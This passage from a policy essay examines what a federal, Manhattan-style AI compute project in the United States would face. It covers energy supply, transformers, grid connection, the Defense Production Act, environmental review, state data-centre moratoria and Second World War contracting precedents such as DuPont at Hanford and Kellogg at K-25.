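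On-site power may also be a temporary fix. The head of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries expects the cost of generating power on site to send data centres back to the electricity companies (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*).

Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine queue. Developers told the Energy Information Administration early in 2026 that they planned to add about 86 GW of capacity that year. Roughly half was solar, more than a quarter was batteries, and only about 6 GW was gas. A 10 GW campus that used 8 GW on average would need more than 30 GW of panels and a very large number of batteries, because the sun doesn't shine most of the time. The panels would cover roughly 200,000 acres, less than half of what Groves took for Hanford. The limit on building solar is partly a policy choice, because the Trump administration has made solar projects harder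 to approve on federal land.

### Transformers, lines and pipelines

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance travel and lower it again for use. A large campus needs them at its power plant and substations. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in mid-2025 that buyers were waiting about two and a half years on average. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by half, but not until 2030.

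Giving the government priority on orders for large transformers would again delay other buyers, including towns that need a replacement after a storm or a fire. The government could also order one standard design in bulk, which would be more useful because factories would not have to design each transformer separately. It would have less power over suppliers than it did in 1943, because the United States imports most of its large transformers.

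Government priority would do much less to speed up transmission lines. The government could get the wire and towers quickly, but a new line usually takes a decade, most of it spent on routes, permits and objections. Putting better wires on an existing route is faster. In October 2025 DOE guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for the utility company AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of its lines. Three months earlier it had cancelled a planned $4.9 billion guarantee for Grain Belt Express, an 800-mile line from Kansas to Indiana. If the government wanted power at one place before 2030, it would mostly have to use spare capacity on existing lines, and once those were full, other users would have to give up some of their capacity.

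Pipelines would be easier. Efficient gas plants producing 10 GW would burn about 1.5 billion cubic feet a day, between 1% and 2% of American production, so the country has enough gas, but the campus would have to be near a supply or get a new pipeline. The Mountain Valley Pipeline in West Virginia and Virginia gives some idea of how political priority can speed up a project. It was years late and tied up in lawsuits when Congress ordered federal agencies to approve it in June 2023, and gas was flowing a year later. But crews had already built most of it, so a new pipeline would take much longer.

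### Joining the grid

Interconnection is the process of joining a power plant or a large user to the grid. Engineers model how the project would affect the surrounding network, the grid operator decides which upgrades the project requires, and then the upgrades are built. If a project drops out, the engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it in the queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in 2023 typically took about five years from their first request to commercial operation, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008.

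Government attention could save time at the study stage with little harm to others, because more engineers and better software can produce more studies. The upgrades are harder to speed up because they need the same transformers and lines as everything else.

A federal campus could also shorten the wait by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity at the busiest times. They did not check whether local lines could carry the extra power, so the real figure is probably lower. The idea suits a government project unusually well because a laboratory can pause a training run on a hot afternoon more easily than a company can slow down a service with a billion customers.

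### What Washington has tried

The main federal attempt to speed up grid connections has moved slowly. On 23 October 2025, DOE told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to write rules for connecting large electricity users (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). DOE wanted final action by the end of April 2026.

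On 18 June FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large electricity users or change them. It asked for faster studies, clearer rules on who pays for upgrades, and new kinds of service for users who can cut their demand. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) says FERC proposed to classify sites of 50 megawatts or more as large, so any serious AI campus would qualify. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any rule. They also did not go as far as the administration had wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

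FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose solutions if the grid operators failed to find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). In October, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to sometimes cut off power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

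The operators' wider proposals arrived in November, three months after the original deadline. PJM now wants to study new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be a real improvement if it worked. The proposals would not affect Abilene or Tennessee, because the main Texas grid and Tennessee are both outside the six regions.

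The administration has also prepared to use the Defense Production Act. In March 2026 President Trump gave DOE the power to allocate contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. In April he signed five determinations that let DOE finance energy supply. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* lists what they cover: coal and other steady power plants, large energy projects, grid equipment, petroleum and natural gas.

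These documents permit spending but don't guarantee it. President Biden signed a similar determination for transformers in June 2022, and in April 2026 the trade magazine ENR reported that federal officials were still citing shortages and long waits.

### Keeping old plants open

DOE has acted fastest where it only had to keep existing plants from closing. In May 2025, eight days before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, DOE ordered it to stay open. DOE used an emergency authority that lasts 90 days at a time, and renewed the order when it ran out. By the end of the year, it had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. Together the plants had a capacity of a little over 4 GW.

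The orders kept that capacity on the grid but added none, and they were expensive. Campbell's owner put the net cost at $80 million for roughly the first four months. The unit in Colorado had already broken down when DOE ordered it to stay available, so the owners had to repair a plant they had meant to retire. Old plants could cover a gap of a year or two while new ones are built, but they are a poor basis for a 10 GW campus because they are scattered across the country and local grids already depend on their power.

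### Nuclear dates

Restarting closed reactors is the quickest nuclear option. Palisades, an 800-megawatt plant in Michigan, has a federal loan of up to $1.5 billion, but its owner, Holtec, missed its target of restarting it by the end of 2025. Constellation had already moved the planned restart of its undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island from 2028 to 2027 when it got a $1 billion federal loan in November 2025. NextEra hopes to reopen Duane Arnold in Iowa in early 2029. Together the three plants would supply about 2.2 gigawatts, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

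Federal regulators have sped up their reviews of new reactor designs. Their staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. TerraPower still has to build the reactor, which will produce only 345 megawatts, starting around 2030 at the earliest.

President Trump's orders of May 2025 set more ambitious dates. They called for three test reactors to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026, which they can do without generating electricity, and for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. In October 2025 the government agreed to a partnership with Westinghouse and its owners to build at least $80 billion of new reactors. Even if construction of all ten large reactors starts on time and takes half as long as Vogtle's did, they would produce no power until the mid-2030s.

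## What the government could legally command, and what states and towns could block

Priority orders for turbines, quicker permits and new power lines all depend on legal authority, and the wartime government had much more of it than today's government does. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the president ration scarce materials and let agencies occupy land as soon as they had asked a court to condemn it.

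### Land, materials and money in the war

The Army went to court to take the Oak Ridge site about three weeks after Groves took charge. Around 1,000 families lived on the 59,000 acres. Some had six weeks to leave and others had two, and the Army paid an average of about $47 an acre. At Hanford in 1943, it removed roughly 1,500 people from farms and small towns and cut off the Wanapum, a Native American people, from their fishing grounds. Owners could contest the price but could not keep the land. Hanford juries often awarded more than the Army had offered, and the Army was still settling claims in 1946, long after the reactors had started.

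The War Production Board reserved its top priority rating, AAA, for emergencies. Groves used it to clear bottlenecks but placed most orders under lower ratings, because using AAA constantly would have disrupted other war programmes.

Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for. The War Department put the project's costs under vague headings in the Army's budget. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, asked about the Hanford site, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Officials briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June, and the leaders got the funds approved without explaining their purpose to other members.

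The government can still take land quickly. Under a 1931 law, it becomes the owner when it files a declaration in court and deposits what it estimates the land is worth. A 1970 law now requires it to give residents at least 90 days' notice and pay their moving costs, which would hardly delay a campus. Hiding the money would be much harder. Congress funds secret programmes, but the entire American intelligence budget was about $106 billion in 2024, less than the $130 billion a year that a Manhattan-sized AI project would spend.

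### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The closest modern equivalent to the wartime powers over industry is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Congress let four of its seven titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

| Title | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Current |
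| II | Requisition property | Expired 1953 |
| III | Lend, guarantee loans, buy and subsidise to expand production | Current |
| IV | Control wages and prices | Expired 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Expired 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and property loans | Expired 1953 |
| VII | Collect information; set up voluntary agreements with industry | Current |

Title I contains two powers, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The government routinely uses the first to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Under the second, the president can make a company accept a contract and can decide how to allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but have rarely used it since. Before controlling how a material is distributed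 in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without serious disruption.

A Title I order does not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but it does bind Nvidia, AMD and Google, which design the chips and control where most of them go. The government could therefore order Nvidia to supply a federal campus before its other customers.

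Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, so it suits turbines and transformers better than Title I does, but its usefulness depends on funding. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA work since fiscal year 2020, most of it for Covid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, with large amounts for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Even if Congress approved the full request and all of it went to AI, it would cover only about three-quarters of the $41 billion cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

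Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets competing companies cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law. In June 2026 President Trump authorised such agreements for munitions after finding conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. He could make the same finding about AI.

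### A law renewed a few months at a time

Most of the DPA lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 2026 and again to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moved the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Members were mainly voting to keep the government open, so those margins are weak evidence of support for the DPA.

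The provisions on voluntary agreements would survive a lapse because they have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. But a campus takes about two years to build, and its managers could not plan around priority orders that might lose their legal basis every few months.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and narrow Title I. A president would then be able to use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

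The emergency condition might not restrain the government much. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 and cited it in the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), which deals with grid equipment. The eighteen-month limit would matter more, because the wait for most large transformers is longer than that.

### Spending and threats

Presidents have used the DPA on AI companies mainly to get information or to apply pressure. The Biden administration used Title VII to make developers report on their training runs, under an order that Trump has since revoked. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the law on Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lawfare reports that within days the administration had apparently dropped that idea, and instead called the company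 a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government.

In November the *Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the DPA to push Nvidia into rehiring Jensen Huang as chief executive. The law does not let a president choose a company's managers, but an official told the newspaper that the government could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The Pentagon denied that its leaders had proposed using the law this way.

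Such threats may get quick results, but they use up goodwill that a long project would need. After the Anthropic dispute, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that Hegseth could "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the DPA (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

For energy, the administration has mostly offered money. Its April 2026 determinations do not require companies to do anything, as Foley & Lardner point out in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. The determinations did waive the usual preconditions, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid*. One is that Congress must approve spending above $50 million to fix any one shortage.

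The money comes from a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists what the Department of Energy has promised so far:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants;
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California;
- up to $50 million to add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia;
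- $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

The transmission upgrade should take two years, far less time than a new line would, but it would carry less than a third of the power a one-gigawatt campus needs. Republicans facing election that November attended two of the announcements. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The list supports his argument. It is also a warning for a federal AI project, which would have to choose sites for their power supply rather than to win swing voters.

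### The steel case and the tariff case

The most important legal test of presidential power over industry began in April 1952, when President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Korean War was under way and a steel strike was about to begin. A district judge blocked the seizure three weeks later, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no authority to order it. The Defense Production Act still included a requisition power at the time, but the administration had not used it because it thought the procedure was too slow.

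Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has not spoken, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Congress has authorised priority orders under Title I. A president who seized data centres without authorisation from Congress would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress gave presidents a requisition power and then let it expire.

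Courts have recently become stricter about old emergency laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected President Biden's plan to cancel about $400 billion of student debt under a law meant for emergencies. On 20 February 2026 it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow a president to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that a law gives the executive vast economic power.

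The DPA is less vulnerable to this argument than the tariff law was, because it says plainly that the president may direct private industry. But Rozenshtein thinks the government's case gets weaker the further its demands go beyond priority access to existing products. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has written that if Congress wanted to make companies supply things they do not normally sell, the law ought to say so.

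### Pooling private compute

If a president wanted to put most of the country's AI chips to work on one federal training run, priority orders would be the safest way to begin. Cloud companies already sell computing time, so the government would be ordering an existing product and would only displace other customers. It would still have to pay. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and taking over the same machines for a year would cost the government a similar amount.

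Allocation could go further, with officials deciding which customers Amazon or Microsoft had to cut off. The government has a respectable case based on the statute's wording, which covers services and facilities and lets the president set whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. But a court might well doubt that Congress meant a power used to ration copper to cover taking over most of an industry's output.

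Because refusing is a crime, a company that objected would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which the judge could do within days. The steel case took only 55 days from the seizure to the Supreme Court's decision. Berg and Ho's imagined training run lasts 100 days, so the government could lose the machines halfway through.

Permanent ownership would require a new law and far more money, because the Constitution entitles owners to fair compensation. The United States may have roughly 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which would cost about $800 billion new at about $27,000 each. Many are older and worth less, but even half that sum would use up three years of a Manhattan-sized budget, and the purchase would not add any chips to the country's supply.

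The DPA also does not let the government force researchers to stay in their jobs. If the government took the machines against the companies' wishes, the people who know how to run them might resign.

A voluntary agreement under Title VII avoids most of these problems. The companies would pool some of their compute under government supervision, and nobody would need to win a lawsuit. This resembles the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner expects. The threat of compulsion could help persuade companies to join, since they may prefer negotiating a deal to fighting an order. The agreement would give the government less control than Groves had, because companies could leave.

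### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, but it does not forbid harmful projects. Opponents of a project sue over gaps in the study, which can delay construction for years. In the 2010s, the most detailed kind of study, an environmental impact statement, took about four and a half years on average.

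The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies when a federal agency builds, pays for or permits something. A company that builds on private land with its own money can often avoid most of the law's requirements, which is one reason private campuses have gone up so quickly. If the government built the same campus, it would normally have to do an environmental review, so federal direction would add a legal obstacle that private projects mostly do not face.

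Federal environmental review has become less of an obstacle. A 2023 law set a deadline of two years for an impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in favor of an 88-mile railway meant to carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the reviewing agency for not studying the extra drilling and refining that the railway might lead to. The justices said agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much detail to include.

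So an agency planning an AI campus would probably not have to study the gas wells that would supply it, but would still have to study a power station on the site, because that would be part of the same project.

Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, July 2025) covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. It tells agencies to offer federal land for these projects and to look for ways to exempt them from full environmental review. It also tells agencies to presume that NEPA does not apply to a project if federal aid covers less than half its cost. This presumption helps a company with a modest federal loan but would not help a campus that the government paid for in full. That summer's budget law lets developers pay 125% of the cost of a review in return for an environmental impact statement within a year.

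The House passed a broader bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025. It would cut the deadline for filing most lawsuits over permits from six years to 150 days. Congress could also exempt a national AI project from federal environmental review outright, as it did for many of the chip factories.

### What a state can do on federal land

A town cannot use its zoning rules to stop the federal government from building on federal land, which is an advantage for a state-directed project. It is less clear whether a town could use them to stop a private company from building on federal land it leases.

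States keep other powers at federal sites. Congress requires federal facilities to follow most state air and water pollution rules, and state agencies usually issue the air permits for gas turbines. The developers of the campus at Portsmouth, the former uranium plant in Ohio, have had to apply for a permit. The president can exempt a federal facility from the air rules if the country's paramount interest requires it, but only for a year at a time. Federal laws on endangered species and historic sites also apply.

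The Constitution Pipeline shows how a state can stop a project that the federal government supports. Federal regulators approved it in 2014, but it stalled after New York refused a water permit in 2016, using its authority under the federal Clean Water Act. The $42 million from the DPA fund may help pay for construction, but the project would still need the state's consent. A federal campus on government-owned land could face the same problem with the gas or power line leading to it.

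### Moratoria

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to stop new large data centres. Her order tells the state's environmental department to pause incomplete permit applications for sites that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The governor's office says the pause will last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no such limit. The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium in June, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

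New York has hardly any large data centres, as Izaguirre (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, but its moratorium could still affect many planned ones. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of large data centres to the state's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. That is more than a Manhattan-sized budget would buy in three years, although developers often file requests for sites they never build.

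States that had welcomed data centres have also turned more cautious. Texas temporarily froze its approvals in August. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted of a huge Amazon investment in 2025 but imposed strict requirements on new sites a year later. In Michigan, the Republican candidate for the Senate backed a one-year moratorium. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The data center era that's reshaping America* that top Republicans, whom he does not name, feared the issue alone could cost them the Senate. Bipartisan opposition is harder for a president to override because members of the president's own party have to face the voters.

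Even after local officials approve a project, a court can block it over a procedural error that would not have stopped the Manhattan Project. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres, because Prince William County had not given proper newspaper notice of a public hearing. The developers appealed.

### Electricity bills and the replies to opponents

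Many residents think data centres are raising their electricity bills, and in some places they are right. The grid operator PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in future years. PJM's independent monitor calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26, more than 60% of the total. Households pay part of that through their bills.

The effect varies by place. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price rises. A utility's lines cost about the same however much power they carry, so extra customers can lower each household's share until the grid runs out of spare capacity and the utility has to build more.

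Supporters of the build-out argue that local refusals harm the whole country. Trump called data centres a "Golden Goose" in August and said that China "could not be happier" with the opposition, according to International Business Times' *Trump Warns Cities Against Rejecting Data Centers* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) raises the same concern but recommends that officials and companies build public support.

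The Atlantic Council's advice is probably more useful. A county that refuses a data centre loses little of the national benefit and avoids all of the noise, so arguments about China give it no reason to change its mind, but payment might. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to cover the full cost of the electricity its data centres use and to stop asking for local property tax cuts. A federal project could make a similar offer and afford to be generous, since adding 1% to the cost of a gigawatt campus would provide about $410 million for its neighbours.

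In a September 2025 poll by the energy publication Heatmap, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby and 42% said they would oppose one. Politicians' behaviour since then suggests that support has fallen.

### Calls from inside the industry to slow down

Some of the doubts now come from the people who would have to run the machines. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

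Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed in November that the government be able to block risky training runs. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the end of that month, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

None of these proposals would stop anyone from building data centres, and Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Company leaders have an interest in rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet, but the employees who signed the letter have less obvious reason to want such rules.

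The calls still make a crash programme harder to justify. In 1942 the scientists who best understood the bomb pressed the government to hurry, and that helped persuade Roosevelt. A president who asked Congress for $130 billion a year to speed up AI would now have to explain why the leading developers wanted more time. The request would be easier to defend if the government presented the project as a way to control the pace of AI, since it would own the largest campuses and could decide what ran on them. But Congress would then be paying for machines that the government might leave partly idle, while private companies kept building their own.

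## What would be asked of contractors and workers

If Congress paid for a federal AI project, the government would still need companies to build it and workers who would stay until it was finished. In 1942 the Army needed plants that nobody had designed before, and it persuaded companies to build them mainly by taking on nearly all the risk.

### What the Army promised its contractors

Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays what a company spends and adds a fee agreed in advance. The company earns nothing extra by spending more, but it loses little if the project runs over budget. A fixed price would have made no sense for K-25, because nobody could estimate the cost. A company that guessed too low might have gone bankrupt, as Westinghouse did at Vogtle.

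The M. W. Kellogg Company, which designed oil refineries, took on the design of K-25. An internal history by the Manhattan District lists some unusual terms in its contract:

- Kellogg did not guarantee that anyone could design, build or run the plant successfully.
- It could do the work through a new subsidiary, Kellex, which helped with secrecy and kept the accounts separate.
- The government bought much of the equipment directly, so Kellogg did not have to finance it.
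- Kellogg could pay its top executives more than the usual limit of $9,000 a year.

The fee was low, about 1% of an estimated cost of $254 million, but Kellogg had hardly any of its own money at stake.

DuPont was harder to persuade. Its engineers spent a week reviewing the plutonium research and concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. Groves told the company that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. Crawford Greenewalt, later DuPont's president, recalled in a Nuclear Museum account that it then became "a question of patriotic duty".

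DuPont took a fee of one dollar partly to protect its reputation. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders feared new accusations of profiteering, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*. They also asked for protection from liability and complete control of the work.

Insurers could not provide the protection. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), an extract from Groves's memoirs, explains that sharing such a large risk among insurers would have meant telling too many people the secret. Nobody knew how likely an accident was, or how many years radiation might take to make workers ill. The government therefore accepted all the unusual risks, and Roosevelt initialled a letter approving the arrangement. The government also set up a fund, controlled by DuPont, to keep money available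 for smaller claims for many years. DuPont received its full one-dollar fee soon after Japan surrendered, but government auditors made it return 33 cents because the contract's full term had not yet run.

DuPont's control over the design also benefited the government. Hanford's first reactor shut down within about a day of starting in September 1944, because the reaction produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons. DuPont's designer, George Graves, had added many spare fuel tubes over the physicists' objections. Filling them overcame the xenon, according to Pitt's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*. If the scientists had been able to overrule DuPont, the plutonium bomb might not have been ready in 1945.

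In September 1945, DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement, and it left Hanford the next year despite a plea from the secretary of war. In 1950 it agreed to build new reactors in South Carolina, again for a dollar, as Time's *how to make a buck* reported. This time Greenewalt wanted full responsibility for the plant and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required it.

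Union Carbide ran the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge through a subsidiary and stayed at Oak Ridge until 1984. The government owned the plant, and the company supplied the staff and managers. DOE still runs nearly all its national laboratories this way, so a federal AI campus could use the same arrangement without a new law.

### K-25 from contract to operation

The Army hired Kellogg by letter on 14 December 1942, two weeks before Roosevelt approved the plant. The two sides did not sign the formal contract until 11 April 1944, because they first needed a realistic idea of the job and its cost. By then crews had been building for more than ten months.

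In January 1943, Union Carbide's subsidiary signed up to operate K-25. This was four months before J. A. Jones, the main builder, got its contract, so the subsidiary could help choose the site and comment on the design. Work on the power station began less than two weeks after Jones's contract.

Even the purpose of the plant changed. The first plan was for 4,600 stages that would produce a kilogram a day of 90% uranium-235. In August 1943, after Kellex had estimated the cost of four versions, Groves chose a smaller plant that would enrich uranium only to 36.6%, according to the Manhattan District's general history of K-25. Crews broke ground for the main buildings the next month. The finished plant had 2,892 stages.

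The barrier was still missing. Houdaille-Hershey had prepared a factory in Illinois to make one type, but in January 1944 the project's leaders gave up on that type and had the factory converted to make another. Mass production took ten more months. Meanwhile, Kellogg tested pumps and seals in a ten-stage model with dummy tubes in place of the barriers, and the builders had the first stages at Oak Ridge ready for testing in April.

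Two design choices made this overlap less risky. The designers used four standard stage sizes, although ideally every stage would have been a slightly different size, so that manufacturers could start before the whole layout was final. They also grouped the stages into cells of six that operators could switch off separately. K-25 could therefore start production in parts, as Abilene did.

The contracts also helped, because they let Kellogg redo the work and bill the government. Under a fixed price, each of these changes would have started an argument about who should pay. Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District, told a Nuclear Museum interviewer that the project normally kept enough money to cover its existing commitments and the cost of stopping. Contractors could therefore expect payment even if the Army cancelled.

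### What today's contracting rules allow

In December 1941 Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which let the president exempt agencies from most contracting law. That power no longer exists, but several current rules have exceptions for emergencies.

| Rule | What it normally requires | What an emergency changes |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Agencies let any qualified company bid | An agency can choose a company if delay would do serious harm, usually for up to a year |
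| Bid protests | A prompt protest to GAO stops the work for up to 100 days | The agency can let work continue while GAO decides |
| Audits | Companies open their books on cost-plus work | Very little |
| Fee limits | A fixed fee cannot exceed 10% of estimated cost on most work, or 15% on research | Nothing |
| Spending limits | Officials cannot promise money that Congress has not provided | The president can authorise open-ended protection for unusually hazardous work |
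| Prevailing wages | Builders pay at least the usual local rates | The president can suspend the rule |

The one-year limit would be too short for a campus that takes two years to build, but the head of an agency can extend it. The agency head can also skip competition when that is in the public interest, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. So an energy secretary could pick a company almost as directly as Groves picked DuPont.

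Lawsuits are a bigger risk. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, a judge stopped the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. An agency that overrides the pause during a GAO protest can still lose in court, and the companies most likely to bid for an AI campus can afford to sue.

Agencies can avoid many federal procurement rules by using an agreement called an "other transaction". Congress created this authority for NASA in 1958 and later extended it to the Defense Department and DOE. Operation Warp Speed bought Pfizer's vaccine this way. A company that completes a prototype for the Defense Department can sometimes get the production order without another competition. But in 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's protest against a cloud computing deal because the Army had not met the conditions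 for skipping that competition. DOE's authority covers research, development and demonstration, which suits a new reactor better than a standard data centre.

The closest thing to DuPont's protection is Public Law 85-804, from 1958. It lets the president authorise agencies to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks, but not to waive open competition or the limits on fees. A separate law protects DOE contractors against claims from nuclear accidents.

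A data centre builder would hardly need such protection, since insurers understand ordinary construction risks. An AI developer might ask for it in case a model it trained for the government caused serious harm. It is unclear whether that would count as an unusually hazardous risk, and officials, much like Groves, would be promising to pay for damage that nobody could estimate.

### Who would play DuPont's part

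DuPont could design, build and run a plant with its own staff. No company today does all of this for AI infrastructure, including the power supply and the models, so the government would have to hire several.

Engineering firms such as Bechtel and Fluor would be the easiest to recruit. They already work for DOE, and they have good reason to prefer cost-plus contracts after heavy losses on fixed-price jobs. About four-fifths of Fluor's order book is now in contracts that reimburse its costs. These firms would probably accept Kellogg's terms for a somewhat higher fee, but they do not control the supply of chips.

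**Electricity companies** would want a guarantee that they would not be left with an unused power station if Congress stopped funding the project. Ohio's regulators have approved a version of this for private campuses, under which large new data centres must pay the utility AEP for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A federal agency would find it harder to make such a promise, because most of its money depends on future votes in Congress.

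**Cloud companies** are the closest equivalents to DuPont, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft design their own data centres and have large engineering staffs, but they also have other customers. At Kellogg's rate of 1%, the fee for a $41 billion campus would be about $410 million. By comparison, OpenAI has reportedly agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over five years for 4.5 GW, or roughly $13 billion a year for each gigawatt. Most of that will cover Oracle's costs, and a contractor using the government's money would take much less risk than Oracle. Even so, the company would have to lend the project its scarcest staff.

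Corporate directors have wide legal freedom to accept a small fee, as DuPont's did. But DuPont's plutonium work did not help a rival, whereas if Amazon built a federal campus, the government might run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models on it. A cloud company might therefore ask to operate the campus, sell its spare capacity, or keep its own place in the queue for chips. The government could use priority orders to pressure a reluctant company, but they would be a poor way to get its best engineers.

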